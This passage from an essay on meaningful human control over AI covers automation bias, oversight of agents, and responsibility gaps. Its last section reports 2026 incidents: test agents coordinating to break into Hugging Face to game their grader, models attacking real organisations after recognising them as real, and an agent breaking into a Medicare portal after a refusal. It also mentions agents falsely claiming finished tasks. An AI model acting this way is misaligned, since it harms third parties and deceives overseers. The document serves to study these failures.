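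*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) examines a further problem for both conditions when the reasons do not settle what to do. Suppose a loyal customer asks for a refund one day after the deadline. Kindness favours paying her, equal treatment favours refusing, and Marta may have no view about which matters more. Either decision would fit Marta's reasons, so it is unclear what the agent should track, and if it paid, she couldn't fully explain why. Marta could pick an arbitrary rule for refunding a kettle, but such a rule would be much harder to accept for deciding who gets a hospital bed.

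### Testing what would have happened

Tracking is hard to measure because it concerns what a system would have done in situations that never occurred. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest setting a reasonable threshold for each purpose rather than demanding perfection. Marta's method of changing one detail at a time gives some evidence. If she alters 200 typical requests so that the right answer changes, and the agent gets all 200 right, she can be about 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1.5% of such cases (3 divided by 200, a standard approximation). At 400 requests a day, that still allows up to six mistakes daily.

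The test also covers only the kinds of change she thought of. If it did not occur to her that tone might matter, she would miss the agent that rewards anger. A system can therefore fail the tracking condition for years without anybody noticing, and its makers can never prove that it passes.

Researchers have also tried to measure control by studying the people who use the machines. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) studied people in a driving simulator who overtook other vehicles in dangerous situations while software controlled the speed and part of the steering. The researchers combined measurements of the drivers' behaviour with questionnaires about how much control they felt they had. Using both makes sense because a driver may feel in control of a car that would not respond to her, or distrust a car that does what she wants.

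### What the control is for

People who accept both conditions may value control for different reasons. If they value it for safety, they should give it up wherever it makes things worse, so Marta should stop correcting the agent if her corrections cause more mistakes than they prevent. If they value it because someone must be responsible, they will want an informed manager to answer for the refunds even if she never improves a decision. They may also value control for its own sake, because they think people should run the institutions they live under. That reason isn't very plausible for refunds, but it is much more plausible for schools or the police.

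Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, treat control mainly as a way to manage moral risk. Their alternative to the responsibility gap is the control gap, which they now define as a mismatch between the causal control an agent exercises and the moral control it should have or emulate. They list meaningful human control as one of four ways to close such a gap, along with making artificial agents into moral agents, safety engineering, and social control.

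If that is right, strict payment limits and good fraud detection might make the refund agent acceptable without Marta. Someone who wants control for the sake of responsibility would object that customers would have nobody to question. The first side would spend money on testing the software, and the second on making sure a particular manager understands it.

### Setting the agenda in advance

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, apply tracking and tracing to agents that take too many small actions for anyone to check. In their example, an agent manages the correspondence of a woman who leads a research group, drafting replies, arranging meetings and declining unimportant requests. It handles dozens of items an hour. If it handles forty and she spends a minute on each, checking takes forty minutes of every hour. If she only reviews the overall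 pattern from time to time, she may find a problem only after it has done damage.

For instance, the agent may have a good reason each time it declines a meeting, such as another appointment at that hour. But students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the people it turns away over a week are students, although supervising them is one of her main duties.

Baum and colleagues explain this with a distinction that Santoni de Sio drew with Giulio Mecacci. *Proximal* reasons are close to a particular action, such as a reason to brake now. *Distal* reasons are broader plans and values, such as a driver's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. A car can respond perfectly to proximal reasons without responding to distal ones. The correspondence agent likewise fails to respond to the group leader's commitment to her students.

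They propose that she write a *normative agenda* before the agent starts work. It sets out what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which considerations should guide it when the rules don't cover a case, and when it must hand a matter back to her. A human secretary would learn much of this through training and conversation, but Baum and colleagues think an agent needs it stated explicitly. Because the group leader won't have thought of everything at the start, she then inspects the agent's records for patterns, revises the agenda and repeats the process. She may learn from a week of refusals, for example, how much her students matter to her.

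This supplements ordinary supervision, since the agenda determines when the agent has to call her in. The software must also let her express reasons that have exceptions, read the records without being overwhelmed, and change the agent's behaviour soon after she changes the agenda. Baum and colleagues think people should postpone using high-risk agents that can't yet meet these requirements.

Suppose the agent exposes a confidential draft in a way nobody could have foreseen. Baum and colleagues hold that the group leader still owes her colleague an explanation, because she had an earlier chance to guard against that type of harm. They call this *strict moral answerability*, because it doesn't require fault. If the software failed to follow an adequate agenda, the supplier has to answer for that. When both are answerable, each owes a full explanation, not a share of one. This gives the victim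 somebody to question, but it doesn't close any gap in blame.

An agenda and a folder of inspection records that nobody reads can also make it look as if someone is in control. Baum and colleagues admit that their framework can't prevent this and claim only that it makes the pretence easier to identify. They also cite tests in which agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished, so whoever inspects an agent shouldn't rely on its own account.

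A bigger limitation is that their account of responsibility covers one person supervising agents, but does not yet cover institutions or several people who share the job. Many agents that could harm strangers will work for companies. In the refund case, finance might set the agent's purposes, lawyers its limits and Marta the exceptions. Each could inspect their own part of the agenda while nobody considered how the agent was affecting customers overall.

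### Five roles for the user

Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang proposed a different way to describe control over agents in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). Their five levels correspond to the role that an agent's design leaves for its user:

- an *operator* directs the work, and the agent helps on request;
- a *collaborator* plans and works alongside the agent;
- a *consultant* gives advice and preferences while the agent takes the lead;
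- an *approver* steps in only when the agent is stuck or about to do something risky;
- an *observer* can watch the agent and stop it in an emergency, but has no other part.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang treat an agent's autonomy as a design choice, separate from its capability. They suggest that an independent body could issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which a given agent may operate.

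Such a certificate would be useful to a buyer, but the levels measure involvement rather than meaningful control. In the first refund design, Marta is only an observer of the ordinary refunds, yet the design passes both conditions. An approver who clicks through 400 requests without reading them is more involved than Marta but has less control. The levels also describe only the user, while responsibility may trace back to a manager or designer who never uses the agent.

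### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face take a firmer position in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025). They grade agents by how much the model controls what a program does. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on the program's course. At higher levels, the model chooses which tools to use and which steps to take. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond limits people have set in advance.

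They argue that the risks to people grow as users give up more control, because a mistake or an attack can then do more damage before anyone intervenes. They also see benefits in agents, but think people can get many of them while keeping some control. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that thousands of Soviet missiles were on their way, and people averted disaster by checking other warning systems. The tracking condition gives another reason for caution. Marta could test an agent that only pays or refuses refunds, but nobody can list everything an agent might do if it can write any program.

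A natural reply is that a blanket limit ignores tasks where mistakes do little harm and people can undo them. If an agent writes its own code to sort copies of someone's holiday photographs and sorts them badly, the owner can delete the copies and start again. Even when money is at stake, human control may cost more than it saves. If the refund agent wrongly pays 2% of 1,000 requests, at €30 each, the shop loses €600. If staff spent three minutes checking each request, the work would take 50 hours and cost €1,000 at €20 an hour, even if they caught every mistake.

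Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, therefore match control to risk. They would allow full autonomy for routine tasks such as data entry and basic customer support, require human supervision for moderate risks such as content moderation, and leave the final decision to people for high risks such as surgery. This is more sensible than one rule for everything, but it depends on judging the risk correctly. Small actions can add up, as in the example of the research group, where the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript several times, each time for a decent reason, until confidential work has spread further than its owner would have allowed. A mistake can be reversed only if somebody notices it in time, and a customer who wrongly loses €30 may need the money more than the shop does.

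Mitchell and her colleagues could also reply that the agent with the holiday photographs isn't fully autonomous in their sense if its owner has confined it to a folder of copies. That removes much of the disagreement, because the task is low-stakes only while the agent can't reach anything else. But they still object to *developing* fully autonomous agents, and Feng, McDonald and Zhang's point about design is a problem for that objection. The same model can work under close supervision in one product and run without limits in another, so a ban on development would either cover very capable models in general or apply only to whoever removes the limits. Rules about which files, accounts and tools an agent may use would probably be easier to enforce.

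## Whether supervisors catch a machine's mistakes

Several of the arrangements described so far depend on a person noticing when a machine goes wrong. Ana has to spot the forged bank details among 300 invoices, and the doctors in Utah's pilot have to see when a renewal is unsafe. Requiring a supervisor is a sensible precaution if supervisors catch most serious mistakes, but if they rarely do, the requirement offers little protection and mainly provides someone to blame when a mistake gets through.

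Whether that blame is fair also depends on how often supervisors catch mistakes. If attentive clerks miss four forged invoices in five, missing one is very weak evidence that Ana was careless. The case of the Uber operator in Tempe was different because her phone had distracted her. An organisation may want a supervisor for other reasons, such as giving customers someone to question, but it can't count her as a safety measure unless she catches mistakes.

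### Following the computer against the gauges

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran the classic experiment, reported in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They had 80 students watch several gauges in a simplified flight simulation and respond to certain readings. Half also had a computer that told them when to respond. It was usually right, but it missed a few events and gave wrong advice about a few others. The students knew that the gauges were always correct.

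Students with the computer missed 41% of the events it failed to report, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. When the computer gave wrong advice, students followed it in about 65% of cases, although the gauges in front of them contradicted it.

Students pretending to be pilots have little at stake, but professionals also miss a machine's mistakes. In a 2023 experiment led by the radiologist Thomas Dratsch, 27 radiologists classified mammograms after seeing what they believed was an AI system's suggestion. When the suggestion was correct, they were right about 80% of the time, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time, and even the most experienced were right only about 46% of the time.

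Accepting a machine's output without checking it is sometimes reasonable. Suppose Ana supervises software that makes one mistake in 2,000 payments, a mistake costs €1,000 on average, and a proper check takes three minutes of her time at €20 an hour. Each check then costs €1 and prevents an expected loss of at most 50 cents. Her employer saves money on average when she skips a check, but will still ask her why she skipped it if that payment is wrong.

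### Rare mistakes and rusty skills

People also miss things more often when those things are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had volunteers search cluttered images for tools, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find anything seem to stop searching sooner.

A machine's supervisor may therefore become less effective as the machine improves, but that is not a reason to prefer a bad machine. If Wolfe's figures carried over exactly, a machine that was wrong half the time would leave 35 uncaught mistakes in every 1,000 decisions, and one that was wrong 1% of the time would leave only 3. But the first machine's supervisor would catch 465 mistakes, while the second's would catch 7 and spend just as long looking.

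In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, which is mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, which people lose without practice. An operator who has watched a chemical plant run itself for a year has had no practice at running it, and when she does have to step in, something unusual has probably happened that would be difficult even for someone in practice. Bainbridge also noticed that the people watching the first automated plants had once run them by hand, an advantage their successors would not have.

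There is some evidence of this kind of deskilling in medicine. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 patients after (22.4%). If the AI caused the whole drop, then in about 60 of every 1,000 patients, doctors missed an adenoma they would previously have found.

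The introduction of AI may not have caused the drop in adenoma detection, because nobody randomly assigned patients to the periods before and after it. If the centres tended to use the AI on higher-risk patients, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas to find. The season or another change over those months could also explain part of the difference. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for several differences between the groups, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded. The size of the drop is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

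Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. Perhaps the doctors had just got used to waiting for marks to appear on the screen, a habit they could break quickly. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study with direct evidence of such an effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, have since taken up the question in a prospective trial, which also covers what doctors may learn from the AI.

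### Whether two are better than one

Even a supervisor who catches many mistakes can make things worse, because she may also overrule the machine when it is right. Suppose a machine is right in a fraction p of cases. Its supervisor corrects a fraction c of its wrong answers and spoils a fraction w of its right ones. Together they are right in a fraction

p(1 − w) + (1 − p)c

of cases. This is higher than p only if

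c / w > p / (1 − p).

If the machine is right 73% of the time, the supervisor has to be at least 2.7 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, or her changes will lower overall accuracy. If the machine is right 99% of the time, she has to be at least 99 times as likely.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In over 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The experiments measured performance in different ways, so the researchers expressed each difference in standard deviations. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever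 was better.

When people performed better than the AI, combining the two outperformed either alone, scoring 0.46 standard deviations higher than the people. When the AI performed better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone.

One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss shows this clearly. People did different tasks with help from an AI that was 73% accurate on each. When they judged whether hotel reviews were fake, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. When they identified birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. By the formula above, they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes about birds, even if they never overrode a correct answer. Presumably, people who know birds can also tell when the AI has misidentified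 one, while people who can't recognise a fake review can't tell when to trust the AI.

The best argument for handing a decision to a machine is that it decides better than the staff. But staff are least likely to improve a machine's decisions when it decides better than they do, which is a problem for anyone who wants a supervisor as a safeguard. Telling staff more about the machine's answer may not help much. In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor the AI's stated confidence made a significant difference on average.

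The pattern has held up in newer experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35, though only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. They say a larger, independent check is needed, so the new figures deserve somewhat less trust than the old ones.

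The newer analysis also found better results where people and the AI did different parts of the task. The Swedish breast screening trial divided the work in a similar way, with the program deciding which scans needed a second reader and radiologists reading the scans. The analysis's finding is exploratory, because experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways, but it suggests that having people supervise a machine's complete decision may be a poor way to use them.

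Both analyses measured average performance, mostly on tasks where all mistakes counted equally, so neither shows that supervisors are useless. A supervisor who wrongly blocks ten refunds but prevents one wrongful arrest is well worth having, even though they lower the average. The experiments provide little evidence about how often people catch the rare mistakes that would do serious harm, and the research on rare targets gives reason to worry that people miss them.

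### Approving what an agent does

AI agents take many small actions, most of them harmless, so a person who reviews each one approves nearly all of them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action by default, but users could let it run without asking. New users did this in roughly 20% of sessions, and users who had completed around 750 sessions did it in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work compared with 5% for new users.

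Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent and have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the figures fit other explanations too. Users who approve every step can refuse an action when asked, so they have less need to interrupt. People who found the agent unreliable may have stopped using it long before their 750th session, leaving the more trusting users. Many interruptions also had nothing to do with mistakes. In 17% of interruptions, the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much, and in others the user had received enough help.

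More importantly, the study doesn't show how many mistakes users missed. A user who interrupts often may be stopping every serious mistake or very few. The company was also studying its own product, and it wants people to get as much independent work from that product as possible. It used its own model to classify the reasons for the interruptions. A less reassuring result is that, among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex.

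Anthropic's announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that people asked to approve an agent's commands caught few of the dangerous ones, and fewer as sessions went on. This fits the older research, though the announcement promotes the company's automated replacement for such approvals.

An organisation can lose much of its oversight without anyone deciding to reduce it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the developers' output within a year. Developers there submit each change to a program as a *pull request*, which a colleague would usually read before the change went in. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, about 90% of pull requests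 were labelled as created by AI.

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. As a result, roughly four times as many pull requests as before were merged without a written comment from a person. Each reviewer still commented on around three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. The share of pull requests that received automated review grew from 19% to 84%.

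The study found no sign that quality fell. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. There are at least three possible explanations. The automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or the human reviewers may never have caught very much. The damage may also take longer to appear, since these measures cover only a short time and miss problems such as code that nobody understands any more. The study does not show which explanation is right. It covers one enthusiastic company, and developers chose when to start using AI.

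Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them. Users stop paying attention to what they approve ("approval fatigue"). As they do less of the work themselves, they also lose the knowledge needed to spot mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues worry that this could also affect the agents. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the agent will learn to produce confident summaries that leave out the difficulties, even if nobody intends it to.

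The paper argues from other people's research and adds no new test, and the feedback loop remains a prediction. Much of that research concerns people who use AI to help with a task, such as writing an essay, and supervising an agent may affect them differently. People might also adapt, as they did when they learned not to trust everything a search engine turned up. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people documents to evaluate, while an agent acts on their authority and keeps going. That difference is real and makes adapting harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

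### A supervisor as a licence

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. He cites evidence that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and argues that the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable. Officials who would hesitate to let an inaccurate program decide who gets a benefit feel safe buying it if an employee signs off on each decision. The agency can then blame that employee when something goes wrong.

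Suppose an agency would let a program make 100,000 decisions a year without a supervisor only if it was wrong in at most 0.5% of cases, or 500 a year. If the agency believes that a supervisor will catch 90% of mistakes, it may accept a program that is wrong in 2% of cases, since it expects only 200 of the 2,000 mistakes to get through. If the supervisor actually catches 20%, 1,600 people suffer from a wrong decision. Even though she has done her job as well as anyone could, the public would have been better off with the 0.5% limit and no supervisor.

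Green's argument depends on what the agency would have done without the supervisor. Some agencies would have bought the same program anyway. Michigan, for example, let MiDAS make fraud findings with no one to check them. Even a supervisor who caught one mistake in five would have spared thousands of people there a false accusation. So the argument is strongest where a legislature or court allows the program only because of the promise of human review.

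Green wants an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that there is evidence the proposed kind of oversight works. He doesn't conclude that agencies should simply remove the supervisors. This requirement seems right, and it moves the burden from the supervisor to the people who gave her the job. An agency without that evidence could still use the algorithm for something less dangerous, such as deciding which files an official reads first.

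### Remedies, tested and untested

One proposal is to make people think before they see the machine's answer, or before they approve it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that users record their own decision first, or that the software ask them at important moments what evidence would change their mind. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested versions of this in *To Trust or to Think*, giving 199 people an AI's advice about changing the ingredients of meals. Some had to decide for themselves first, some had to wait for the advice, and some saw it only if they asked. These people followed wrong advice less often than people who saw it immediately with an explanation, although they still followed it fairly often. They also tended to dislike the designs that helped them most.

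Supervisors can also do better when they have to justify themselves. In a follow-up experiment in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students that they would have to account for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. These students made fewer of the errors found in the first study. But both experiments were short, and a clerk who has to write a reason for each of 300 approvals will probably be reusing the same reason by the end of the week.

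The obvious remedy for deskilling is to practise without the machine. In 2013, the American aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. The Polish study suggests that doctors may need such practice too, but also that it may not be enough. After the AI arrived, the 19 doctors still performed 648 colonoscopies without it in three months, or about 34 each. If the AI caused their results to drop, that much practice did not prevent it. Practising on patients also carries a risk when the AI is good, because the doctor may miss an adenoma that the AI would have marked. Doctors could avoid this by practising on recordings.

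A third idea is to ask for fewer but more meaningful approvals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that nobody can approve every action in a long task. It recommends human decisions at points chosen by how risky, sensitive and reversible an action is, with fewer approvals for agents that have proved reliable. This is guidance, not an experimental result, but a little evidence supports it. Anthropic reports that users reject an agent's whole plans far more often than its single actions. That suggests they read the plans more closely, although a user may reject a plan because she prefers another approach, not because she has noticed a danger.

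If only 20 of the day's 300 invoices reached Ana, she could spend three minutes on each instead of twelve seconds. But somebody would have to choose the 20. The forged invoice matched the order and the delivery, so a program that passed on only mismatches would have paid it without her seeing it. The company would have needed a rule, in place before the forgery arrived, that sent every change of bank details to a person.

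Employers can also test supervisors while they work, which addresses the problem of rare mistakes more directly. Airport scanners occasionally show staff false images of weapons, so that staff see weapons more often and managers learn how many they catch. Mitchell and colleagues propose similarly planting known errors in an agent's output, though they warn that an employer could use the results for surveillance. Ana's company could slip six forged invoices a day into her list and make sure that none was paid. If she caught 12 of the 60 she saw in two weeks, the company would know that her check stops about one forgery in five, and it would have little reason to blame her for missing a real one.

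## Whether developers can foresee what their agents will do

If Ana misses a forged invoice that almost anyone would have missed, the next people who might be blamed are those who built the software or chose to use it. Matthias argued that the makers of a learning machine may be no more to blame than she is, because they could not have predicted what it would do. A gap in blame therefore requires a harm that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, or that nobody could have prevented. Philosophers used to debate this with invented examples, such as lifts and robot dogs. In 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations' computers, and enough is now public about what people knew beforehand to test the argument on those events.

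### A lamp in a manhole

In 1958, Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion, and he fell in and was severely burned. The defence argued that nobody could have predicted the explosion. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords held that this didn't matter, because anyone could have predicted that a child might burn himself on an unattended lamp, even if not in the way it happened.

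Liability for negligence generally depends on whether a careful person would have foreseen the kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. Almost every accident is unpredictable if described in enough detail, so almost nobody would be liable under a stricter test. Precautions also tend to work against many sequences at once. For example, a watchman at the manhole would have prevented the explosion even without knowing that lamps can explode.

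A formula that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 makes the same point. It is careless to omit a precaution if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L its size. Suppose an AI agent could get out of its test environment in 10,000 different ways, each with a probability of one in 500,000, and would do $10 million of damage. For any particular way out, P × L is $20, so no serious precaution would ever seem worth it. But the probability that the agent gets out in some way or other is about 2%, which makes P × L about $200,000. A developer who saves $50,000 by not watching the test is then careless, even though the actual escape will surprise everyone.

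Deciding how broad a kind should be is harder. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, an English case from around the time of the Edinburgh one, a worker knocked a cover into a vat of extremely hot liquid. Nobody knew that the cover would react with the liquid, which erupted a minute or two later and burned a man standing nearby. The Court of Appeal held that the employer was not liable, because only a splash was foreseeable. It could just as well have said that burns from hot liquid were foreseeable. As with the care robot that hurt Tom, it makes sense to choose a description that points to some precaution. "An agent may do harm" is too broad, since the only precaution it suggests is not to build agents. "An agent may leave its test environment to look for answers" suggests checking for ways out of the environment and watching the test.

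### Seven hundred agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, tests how well its models can attack software. In July 2026 it gave tens of thousands of agents a test called ExploitGym, in which each had to break into a practice program using one specified flaw. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with each other. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

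In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of the agents communicated on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. (Two of the three investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.) No person had told the agents to do this. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the permitted way, so they looked for another way to pass. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic marking worked. They expected the marking program to search their records for cheating, but OpenAI's version didn't.

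The agents often recognised in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that hesitated over harming real systems until another agent posted the word "GO", which the first agent treated as permission. A few agents refused to take part.

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble well before July. According to the company's technical report, published at the same time, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board in late May, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents in an ExploitGym test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' activity brought down an internal service, and investigators found that agents had taken control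 of it. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed its tests on 7 July. The leaders who dealt with the problem did not realise that the agents had a message board, or why it mattered, and by 8 July the agents had a new one.

OpenAI already had programs that read models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run them on this test. It estimates that the current version of these programs would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because the company had improved its monitoring with the incident in mind. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced a break-in by attackers it could not yet identify, and told Hugging Face the next day.

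OpenAI accepts that the incident "should never have occurred". Its technical report says only that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but its shorter account admits a fault by saying they "should have". No outsider has settled which wording is right. Wijk and colleagues did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response to the warnings, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, so the account of what its staff knew comes from OpenAI itself.

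### Six runs out of 141,006

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of 141,006 runs, the earliest of which was in April.

Anthropic had instructed the models to attack a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. It had also told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environments. While following the instruction to attack, the models broke into the wrong target.

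The models differed in what they did when their targets looked real. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that it was attacking a real company but carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation and published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model stopped once it had evidence that its target was real. Anthropic sees this as consistent with newer models behaving better, but rightly says that three incidents are too few to be confident.

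Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection. Someone reading 1,000 of the records at random would have had only about a 4% chance of opening one of the six. But she could probably have found the fault before the tests began by trying to load a web page. Anthropic accepts that checking the connections and watching the tests live could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. It found all three incidents on 24 July and began telling the victims three days later. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed anything.

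Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone" and in the spirit of a blameless postmortem, a review meant to find causes without assigning blame. The company therefore accepted a duty to put things right but left open whether anyone had been careless.

### Twelve weeks to report a break-in

An earlier incident was the last to come to light. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get unpublished data from an Australian health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and copied public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of messages that the government tabled in parliament. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Infobae's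 *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that the data were aggregated and that the government believes the agent reached no personal information.

In the Medicare case, someone had asked the agent to do research that involved no hacking, and when it was refused, it found a way around the refusal. The case is therefore better evidence than the Anthropic incidents that an agent may break into a system when no instruction suggested it.

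OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, 53 days later, during a review of billions of runs. It told the Australian authorities 30 days after that, by emailing an address for tips from the public. Some of the delay was the government's. Staff at the agency that runs Medicare first looked at the email the following afternoon, in a daily check of that inbox, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

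In October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee that the breach should not have happened and that the company's response was not good enough. He said OpenAI now watches models in real time during tests, with an alarm that goes off if they use the internet unexpectedly; presumably no such alarm was working in June.

### Carelessness or surprise?

Most of the mistakes in these cases are familiar from older industries. People assumed a connection was closed without checking, restarted a test before they understood what had gone wrong in the last one, and sent bad news to an inbox that someone reads once a day. Such mistakes account for nearly all of the Anthropic incidents, and criticising them requires no new theory of responsibility.

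The attack on Hugging Face fits the gap argument better. Hundreds of agents with different tasks divided the work among themselves, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. They also used software flaws that nobody at OpenAI knew about. If an engineer had predicted all this in April, it would have seemed far-fetched.

By 7 July, however, OpenAI's staff had seen agents communicate, reach the internet without permission and take over an internal service. They could easily have foreseen that agents in the next test might break into somebody else's systems. OpenAI also had some reason to expect trouble from ExploitGym itself, because its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Training had also sometimes rewarded models for getting round restrictions, though OpenAI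 seems to have discovered how often only afterwards.

A defender of the gap could reply that OpenAI might have foreseen one agent straying from its task, but not 700 working together. Negligence law would generally not accept this as an excuse. Someone who carelessly causes a foreseeable kind of injury has to pay for all of it, even if the victim has an unusually thin skull and suffers far more than anyone could expect. Blame may be different, because it seems fair to blame a person less for a disaster if she had reason to fear only a mishap.

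Even if OpenAI as a company knew enough, it may be hard to find an employee who did, a problem large organisations can have without any AI. The team that saw the message board in May was not running the tests in July, and the leaders handling the July repair did not understand what the board meant. The staff on call on 27 June knew about the board and decided not to stop the test, but whether that was careless depends on their instructions and on how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

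The best candidate for a gap due to AI is a hypothetical harm. OpenAI had no obvious reason to expect an agent to leave a note for other agents when one first did so in May. If that note had led directly to a serious break-in, it would have been much harder to say who should have foreseen the break-in. Even then, OpenAI could have foreseen that agents would cheat. Its own account mentions a game-playing program, well known for about a decade, that collected points by repeatedly hitting the same targets instead of finishing a boat race.

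The companies' explanations also serve their interests. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of its models' values, which protects the models' reputation. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" for the world, which makes its staff look less careless. Both descriptions may still be accurate, and Anthropic admits that one of its models kept attacking a company it had recognised as real.

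### After the first incident

A harm is easier to foresee once a similar one has happened. Anthropic apparently noticed nothing wrong for about three months, then began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure. A developer whose agent breaks out of a test today cannot say that nobody had thought of the possibility. If the first harm of each kind makes later ones foreseeable, gaps in blame should be rare, and each should cover only the first case.

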